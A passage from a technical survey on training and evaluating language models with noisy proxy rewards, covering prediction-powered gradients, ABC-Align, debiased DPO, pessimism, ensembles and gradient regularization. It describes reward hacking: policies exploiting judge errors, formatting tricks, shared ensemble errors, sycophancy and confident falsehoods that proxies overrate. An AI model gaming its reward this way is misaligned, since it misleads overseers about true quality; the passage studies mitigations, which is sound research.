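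Dorner and colleagues calculated the most that real judges could reduce the number of gold labels needed on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and MT-Bench. The reduction was less than a factor of two except when the strongest judges graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model, and on MMLU it was often far smaller. In another test, Llama 3.1 405B gave the probability that an answer was correct instead of a yes-or-no verdict. This saved more labels, but the reduction stayed below a factor of two when the graded model was about as strong as the judge or stronger. These models date from 2023 and 2024, but the theorem applies to a judge of any strength if the model it grades is at least as accurate.

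The limit has several conditions, and relaxing them gives possible ways around it:

- The judge must be no more accurate at judging than the model is at the task. Judging can be much easier than answering, for example when a proof is hard to find but easy to check, and a lab may have enough data to train a specialized judge.
- The lab must choose the answers to label at random. It could instead focus on the ones where labels are most informative, a possibility that the version published in 2025 didn't explicitly exclude. Dorner and colleagues tried PPI with separate groups of answers, but at the frontier it rarely did more than twice as well as ordinary sampling from the same groups.
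- The estimate must be unbiased. The method by Shen and colleagues isn't, so the theorem doesn't cover it.
- The lab must estimate the judge's errors anew for each model. If it could safely assume that they stay the same, it could reuse old gold labels and might need only a few new ones.

The last condition helps explain why Landesberg and Narayan reported costs about 14 times lower. They reused a calibration from one policy to evaluate others, and compared their cost with that of labeling every answer, rather than that of the smaller gold-labeled sample that would have given the same precision.

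## Accounting for proxy error during training

Prediction-powered inference corrects the reported score of a finished model, but by then the proxy's errors have already shaped the model. If a lab can collect a few gold labels during training, it can apply the same kind of correction to every update. Otherwise, it can make the reward more conservative by lowering scores that could easily be wrong.

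### The prediction-powered gradient

Each training step averages a gradient over a batch of examples. Suppose that n examples in the batch have both a gold label and a proxy label, while N others have only a proxy label. The lab can then calculate three gradients:

- g_gold, from the n examples with their gold labels
- g_small, from the same n examples with their proxy labels
- g_large, from the N other examples with their proxy labels

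The prediction-powered gradient combines them:

g = g_gold + λ · (g_large − g_small)

If the lab chose the n examples at random, the difference between g_small and g_large is zero on average, however wrong the proxy is, because both apply the same proxy to random examples from the same pool. This makes g an unbiased estimate of the gradient the lab would get from gold labels on every example.

Adding a term that averages zero helps because it cancels some of the sampling error in a small sample. Suppose the true gradient in some direction is 0.10, and the batch gives g_gold = 0.14, g_small = 0.36 and g_large = 0.30. Both proxy gradients are far too high, but the difference between them suggests that these n examples happen to raise the gradient estimate by about 0.06. With λ = 1, the corrected gradient is 0.14 + 0.30 − 0.36 = 0.08, which is closer to 0.10 than the uncorrected 0.14.

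The correction removes only the noise that the gold and proxy gradients share. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that even with unlimited proxy labels and the best λ, the variance of the update can't fall below (1 − r²)σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the gold gradient for one example and r is the correlation between the gold and proxy gradients. The same factor, 1 − r², limits how many gold labels a judge can save in an evaluation.

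### Accepting some bias

That limit applies only to unbiased updates. ABC-Align gets below it by putting less weight on the gold gradient and more on the proxy's:

g = a · g_gold + b · g_large + (1 − a − b) · g_small

The three weights add up to 1. Setting a = 1 gives the prediction-powered gradient with λ = b, and setting a = 0 and b = 1 gives training on the proxy alone. On average, g_large and g_small both differ from the true gradient by the proxy's gradient bias, and their combined weight is 1 − a. The update's bias is therefore (1 − a) times the proxy's gradient bias, whatever the value of b.

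With B for the size of the proxy's gradient bias and c for the weight 1 − a − b, the mean squared error of an update is

(1 − a)²B² + (a²σ² + c²σ_f² + 2acC)/n + b²σ_f²/N

where σ_f² is the variance of the proxy gradient for one example and C is its covariance with the gold gradient. When N is very large, the last term disappears. The best c is then −aC/σ_f², which leaves a choice of only one weight:

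mean squared error = (1 − a)²B² + a²V/n

This is smallest at

a = B²/(B² + V/n)

Suppose B² = 0.01, V = 1 and n = 100. Then V/n is also 0.01, so a = 0.5, and the mean squared error is 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.005. The unbiased update and training on the proxy alone each have an error of 0.01, which is all noise in the first case and all bias in the second. The table shows how the best weight changes with the number of gold labels.

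| Gold labels per update | Best a | Error with best a | Error of unbiased update | Error of proxy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 400 | 0.8 | 0.002 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |

B measures gradient bias, not the average proxy error. In policy-gradient training, a proxy that overrates every answer by 0.2 causes no gradient bias, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the average update. A proxy that overrates only confident answers biases the gradient toward confidence.

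The trade is less certain to reduce error over a whole training run than the formula implies, because averaging across updates can reduce noise but not bias. If every update in the example used 100 fresh gold labels and the model barely changed in between, the average of four unbiased updates would already be more accurate than the average of four biased ones. A lab with so few gold labels would probably reuse them, though, and then their noise would also recur in every update. Frankel and colleagues acknowledge that the bias persists as long as a stays below 1, and describe a variant meant to remove it gradually.

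The lab also has to estimate B and V while it trains. To estimate B², Frankel and colleagues split the gold-labeled examples into two halves, calculate the gap between the gold and proxy gradients in each half, and multiply the two gaps. The noise in the halves is independent, so it cancels on average, whereas squaring a single gap would count noise as bias. They use such estimates directly in GRPO, where the policy's outputs keep changing. For reward models and DPO, a separate rule slightly adjusts a and b after each step.

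### How well ABC-Align works

The reward-model experiments trained only the final layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which produces the score, on about 80,000 preference pairs. The dataset's own preferences served as gold labels. In one test, Frankel and colleagues kept gold labels for 5% of the pairs and used another reward model to label the rest. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs. "Pooled" means training on both kinds of label as if they were equally good. PP-SSL is an earlier method that keeps a at 1 and tunes λ during training.

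| Source of proxy labels | Agreement with gold | Gold labels only | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B reward model | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B reward model | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large reward model | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align did best in every row, but its result in the last row is hard to explain. The proxy there is an untrained scoring layer that agrees with the gold labels no more often than chance, so its labels contain nothing useful about preferences. A method that relied only on the gold labels would reach 66%, as PP-SSL did. ABC-Align reached 71%, so some of its advantage may come from something other than the proxy's information, perhaps a side effect of how the weights change the size of the updates. The second row also has a better result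 than the first, although its proxy is less accurate.

In a larger set of tests, the team made proxy labels by reversing 5% to 20% of the gold labels at random. With 20% of the labels reversed and gold labels available for only 1% of the pairs, ABC-Align reached 77%, PP-SSL reached 70%, and training on gold labels alone reached 64%. Random reversals are a mild test, because they weaken the training signal without favoring any kind of answer.

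The adaptive weights also matter less than these gaps suggest. With fixed weights, the best biased mixture reached about 69% and the best unbiased one about 67%. With automatic tuning, ABC-Align reached 68%, but PP-SSL reached only about 64%, below the 67% its method could achieve with a fixed weight. Most of the four-point gap between the two adaptive methods therefore comes from PP-SSL's poor automatic tuning.

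For DPO, the team trained all the weights of Llama-3.2-3B on about 60,000 pairs, with 10% of the proxy labels reversed. With gold labels for 5% of the pairs, ABC-Align ordered 72% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 69% for PP-SSL, 67% for pooling and 64% for gold labels alone. These figures measure the preferences implied by the policy's probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues found no visible relationship between that kind of accuracy and win rates, so the DPO result is weak evidence about whether the policy's written answers improved.

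The GRPO experiment measured the outcome of training directly, using the same 3-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems. An answer checker provided the gold-standard scores for some prompts, and a noisy reward model scored the others. ABC-Align solved 72.1% of the test problems when the checker covered 5% of prompts and 75.2% when it covered 30%, 1.5 to 2 points more than PP-SSL. In this experiment, the method calculated its weights from the same batch as the gradients, so the error formula holds only approximately.

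Grading fresh outputs at every step takes almost no effort with an answer checker. If people supplied the gold labels, they would have to grade the current policy's answers throughout training, because labels from an earlier checkpoint come from a different pool of answers and could bias the correction. The ABC-Align experiments did not include this kind of human labeling or any model with more than 3 billion parameters.

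### Debiased preference optimization

Training on a fixed set of preference pairs avoids the need for continual labeling. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, correct the DPO loss instead of the gradient:

corrected loss = loss with AI labels on N pairs − average of (loss with AI label − loss with human label) on n pairs

This is prediction-powered inference with λ = 1, applied to a loss. If the human-labeled and AI-labeled responses came from different models, the method also reweights the human-labeled pairs. A pair gets a weight of four if each of its two responses is twice as likely under the model that generated the AI-labeled data as under the model that generated the human-labeled data.

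The guarantee for this debiased DPO has four main conditions. Human preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model with a reward that the policy can represent, and the set of possible policies can't be too complex. The reference model's probabilities and the weights for reweighting also have to stay above some minimum, and the AI labels must differ from the human ones at a limited rate ν. The gap in reward between the trained policy and the best one is then at most of the order

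√(1/N) + √(ν/n) + √ν · (error in the weights)

leaving out factors for the complexity of the policies, the KL weight and the minimum probability. If the AI labels are wrong 10% of the time, the middle term is as small as it would be with ten times as many human labels and no AI help. With an error rate of 40%, each human label counts as only 2.5.

Xia and colleagues tested the method at that higher error rate. They reversed a random 40% of the labels in each dataset, then restored the correct label for a random 20% of pairs. In another test, a small Qwen model labeled the dialogue pairs and a larger one stood in for the human annotators. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs. The table gives win rates against the starting model for movie reviews and against reference answers for the other tasks.

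| Task | DPO on pooled labels | Debiased DPO | DPO with every label correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive movie reviews | 84% | 93% | 96% |
| Summaries | 65% | 79% | 80% |
| Dialogue | 55% | 67% | 68% |
| Dialogue, labels from the small Qwen model | 72% | 79% | 84% |

The correction clearly beats pooling, but the comparison doesn't include ordinary DPO on only the correct 20% of labels. Without that result, it isn't clear how much the AI labels contributed after correction, if anything. The policies had between 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

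A second method in the same paper, debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), drops the Bradley-Terry assumption. It directly estimates how often people would prefer the policy's output to the starting model's, and corrects that estimate with human labels. Its guarantee is less sensitive to errors in the AI judge, which matter only when multiplied by errors in the estimated distribution that the human-labeled responses were drawn from. If each error is 10%, their product contributes about 1%.

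DIPO's weakness is that it must reweight old human labels to match a policy that keeps changing. A response the policy now writes a hundred times as often gets a hundred times the weight, and a few such responses can dominate the correction. Xia and colleagues cap the weights, but their theory assumes the cap is never reached. In the summary task, DIPO raised the win rate from 66% to 72%, while an offline version of the same objective, trained on the pooled labels with no correction, reached 73%.

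### The same correction for image models

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, independently applied nearly the same loss to two Stable Diffusion image generators. They also show what the correction amounts to for a single pair. The training target for a labeled pair becomes

target = proxy label + (total pairs/labeled pairs) · (human label − proxy label)

Suppose 25% of pairs have human labels. For one of these pairs, the proxy label is 1 (the second image is better) and the human label is 0 (the first is better). The target is then 1 + 4 · (0 − 1) = −3. Multiplying the correction by 4 makes up for similar mistakes in the 75% of pairs without human labels.

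A target of −3 also creates a risk, because the loss keeps falling without limit as the model becomes more certain about that pair, whereas a target between 0 and 1 gives the loss a minimum where training settles. A flexible model could therefore reduce the loss more by becoming extremely certain about a few corrected pairs than by learning the general pattern. The language-model version has the same property. This may not have mattered for the image models because they trained only briefly, for 1,000 steps in one case and 100 in the other.

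With 1,250 human-labeled pairs and 3,750 labeled by a vision-language model, the larger generator scored 22.83 on PickScore, an automated measure of image preference. It scored 22.57 with those human labels alone, 22.61 with pooled labels and 22.84 with human labels on all 5,000 pairs. On a second dataset, the four scores were within 0.07 of each other.

Pham and colleagues also tried labels from CLIP, an older image-text model that agreed with people only about half the time. For the larger generator, corrected CLIP labels gave 22.57, no better than human labels alone, as one would expect from an uninformative proxy. But for the smaller generator they gave 21.90, compared with 21.76 for human labels alone. Like ABC-Align's gain from an untrained scoring layer, this suggests that part of the improvement comes from something other than the information in the proxy's labels.

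The convergence guarantee requires that the proxy learned from different data than the policy. If the generator trains on the human-labeled pairs and then labels new pairs itself, it will already match most of the human labels. The measured error then shrinks toward zero while the errors on other pairs remain, so the correction stops working. A reward model corrected with the pairs it was trained on would have the same problem.

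### Why one overestimate can ruin a choice

All of these corrections estimate the average effect of proxy error, but optimization selects for the highest scores, where the error may be much larger than average.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, derive a bound that makes this precise. Suppose a decision-maker picks the option x with the highest proxy score S(x). The gold score that it gives up, compared with the best option, is at most

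min over x of [(Y(best) − Y(x)) + (Y(x) − S(x))] + max over x of [S(x) − Y(x)]

To prove the bound, we write the loss, Y(best) − Y(chosen), as (Y(best) − S(chosen)) + (S(chosen) − Y(chosen)). Since the chosen option has the highest proxy score, S(chosen) is at least S(x) for every x, so the first part is at most the minimum in the formula. The second part is the chosen option's overestimate, so it can't exceed the largest overestimate.

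Underestimates and overestimates affect the bound very differently. The minimum is small if the proxy scores a single good option fairly, even if it badly underrates everything else, but the maximum is small only if the proxy doesn't overrate any option by much. Suppose 999 of 1,000 answers have accurate scores, the best of them has a gold score of 0.9, and one worthless answer gets a proxy score of 1.0. The decision-maker picks the worthless answer and loses 0.9, which equals the bound.

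Buckman and colleagues apply the bound to reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset, where the algorithm must choose a policy without trying it out. An algorithm that doesn't adjust its estimates for uncertainty needs enough data about every possible policy, since it could overestimate any of them, while a pessimistic algorithm needs good data about only one good policy.

### Lower-confidence scores

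Pessimism replaces each score with a cautious one:

cautious score = S(x) − α · U(x)

Here U(x) is a margin that the proxy error on x is unlikely to exceed, and α between 0 and 1 sets the degree of caution. If the margins hold, the bound becomes

min over x of [Y(best) − Y(x) + (1 + α) · U(x)] + (1 − α) · max over x of U(x)

At α = 1, the maximum disappears, so an option the proxy has no information about can no longer lead to a bad choice. But good options are also penalized more, and Buckman and colleagues expect the best α to lie between 0 and 1.

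For example, suppose answer A has a proxy score of 0.80 with a margin of 0.05, while answer B has a score of 0.90 with a margin of 0.30. With α = 1, the cautious scores are 0.75 for A and 0.60 for B, so the choice switches from B to A, as it does for any α above 0.4. Switching avoids a mistake if B's true value is 0.65, but gives up the better answer if it is 0.92.

The KL penalty is a crude form of the same idea. Buckman and colleagues study penalties on distance from the policy that produced the data, measured by total variation rather than KL divergence. They show that such a penalty is equivalent to subtracting uncertainty while treating everything unfamiliar as maximally uncertain. It therefore discourages a well-understood improvement as much as an untested change, even with unlimited data.

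In a small gridworld, the uncertainty-based method approached the best possible policy as the dataset grew, but the distance-based one didn't. In tests with neural networks on four simplified Atari games, a pessimistic method generally copied a good data-collecting policy and improved on it when the data were more varied. In the game Freeway, though, it barely improved on imitation, while the naive method did almost perfectly with moderately varied data. None of these tests involved language models.

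Best-of-n selection can be pessimistic even without a margin for each output. In the earlier example, where a proxy added 10 points to one output in a thousand, picking the top scorer of 1,000 gave an average gold score of 1.37. Picking at random from the top ten, a rule known as quantilization, gives about 2.4, because usually only about one of the ten is overscored. Quantilization limits how much more likely any output can become, much like the divergence penalties discussed earlier. If the proxy made no errors, quantilization would average about 0.6 points less than taking the top scorer.

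### Ensembles and shared errors

Buckman and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody knew how to calculate useful uncertainty margins for neural networks. A common substitute is an ensemble, a set of reward models that differ in their random starting weights or their training data. The policy's reward is then the ensemble's average score minus a multiple of the spread of the scores, or just the lowest score. An answer that only one model overrates loses most of its advantage.

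The main objection is that members of an ensemble can make the same mistake, and their agreement then looks like certainty. Write the score from member j as

Sⱼ = Y + shared error + own errorⱼ

Averaging k ensemble members divides the variance of their individual errors by k but doesn't reduce the error they share, and the spread between members doesn't reflect that shared error either. Suppose the shared error has a variance of 0.03 and each member's individual error has a variance of 0.01. The average of five members is then typically off by about 0.18, but an estimate based on their spread would be only 0.04. With a hundred members, the typical error would still be 0.17, but the estimate would fall to 0.01.

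Optimization can make this worse. A policy trained on the average minus the spread gets the highest reward for answers that every member overrates by the same amount, so training can push it from exploiting individual errors toward exploiting shared ones.

Experiments described earlier suggest that proxies often share errors. Christian and colleagues traced reward-model biases to the underlying pretrained models, so the members of an ensemble built on a single pretrained model will probably share those biases. Mixing pretrained models helps only with flaws that differ between them. The two proxies that Wang and colleagues tested scored invented details differently on one policy's answers, but both missed sycophancy, so no combination of their scores would have revealed it.

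Using the lower of those two scores as the reward also did worse than using one proxy alone, though two proxies are a very small ensemble. Wolf and colleagues had more success combining 160-million-parameter proxies from successive rounds of training, perhaps because those proxies had learned from different outputs and their errors were less alike.

Disagreement among an ensemble's members is therefore better evidence of error than their agreement is of accuracy. A lab can check how far to trust agreement by collecting gold labels for answers that every member scores highly. If many of those answers are bad, the members share errors and the uncertainty margin is too small.

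### Gradient regularization

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to avoid proxy errors without gold labels, an ensemble or a KL penalty. They train the policy to maximize

average proxy score − γ · ‖gradient of the average proxy score‖²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient is large where a small change to the model's weights would change the score a lot. At the exact top of any peak the gradient is zero, so the penalty doesn't lower the peak itself. It discourages the steep climb toward a narrow one, and so favors broad peaks that the policy can approach gradually.

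The argument for why broad peaks should be safer has three steps:

1. At a broad peak, small changes to the weights barely change the average score.
2. Similar outputs from the policy then usually get similar proxy scores.
3. If true quality changes only gradually between similar outputs, a large jump in the proxy score must be an error, and a policy at a broad peak encounters fewer of these jumps.

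For example, an LLM judge might accept a wrong answer only when it has particular formatting. Removing the formatting makes the score drop sharply, even though the answer is just as wrong as before, so the high score is a narrow peak.

To apply the penalty, Ackermann and colleagues calculate the gradient twice per update, once at the current weights and once at slightly shifted ones. The difference between the two shows how quickly the gradient is changing, and therefore which direction is flatter. They also found that reference resets, which periodically replace the reference model in the KL penalty, lead to flatter regions where the reward model is more accurate.

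They report that gradient regularization beat a KL penalty across their experiments. With a reward model, it produced answers that a GPT judge preferred more often. With rule-based math rewards, it kept the policy from focusing on the required format at the expense of the answer. In one run, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters learned math from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that had access to the correct answers. Gradient regularization prevented the collapse in true accuracy that occurred without it, when the gradient grew sharply just as the policy began to exploit the judge.

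The theory does not closely match this practice. It assumes that outputs vary continuously, whereas text consists of discrete tokens. It also requires a measure of distance under which outputs that are close together have similar quality. Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes the text but can turn a true answer into a false one. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning instead.

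They also point out that their argument covers only errors at narrow peaks, and doesn't show that the method avoids broad regions where the proxy is wrong. For example, if an honesty score overrates every confident answer by about the same amount, small changes in wording won't make the score drop. The policy can then settle on confident falsehoods where the gradient is small, and the penalty won't move it away from them.
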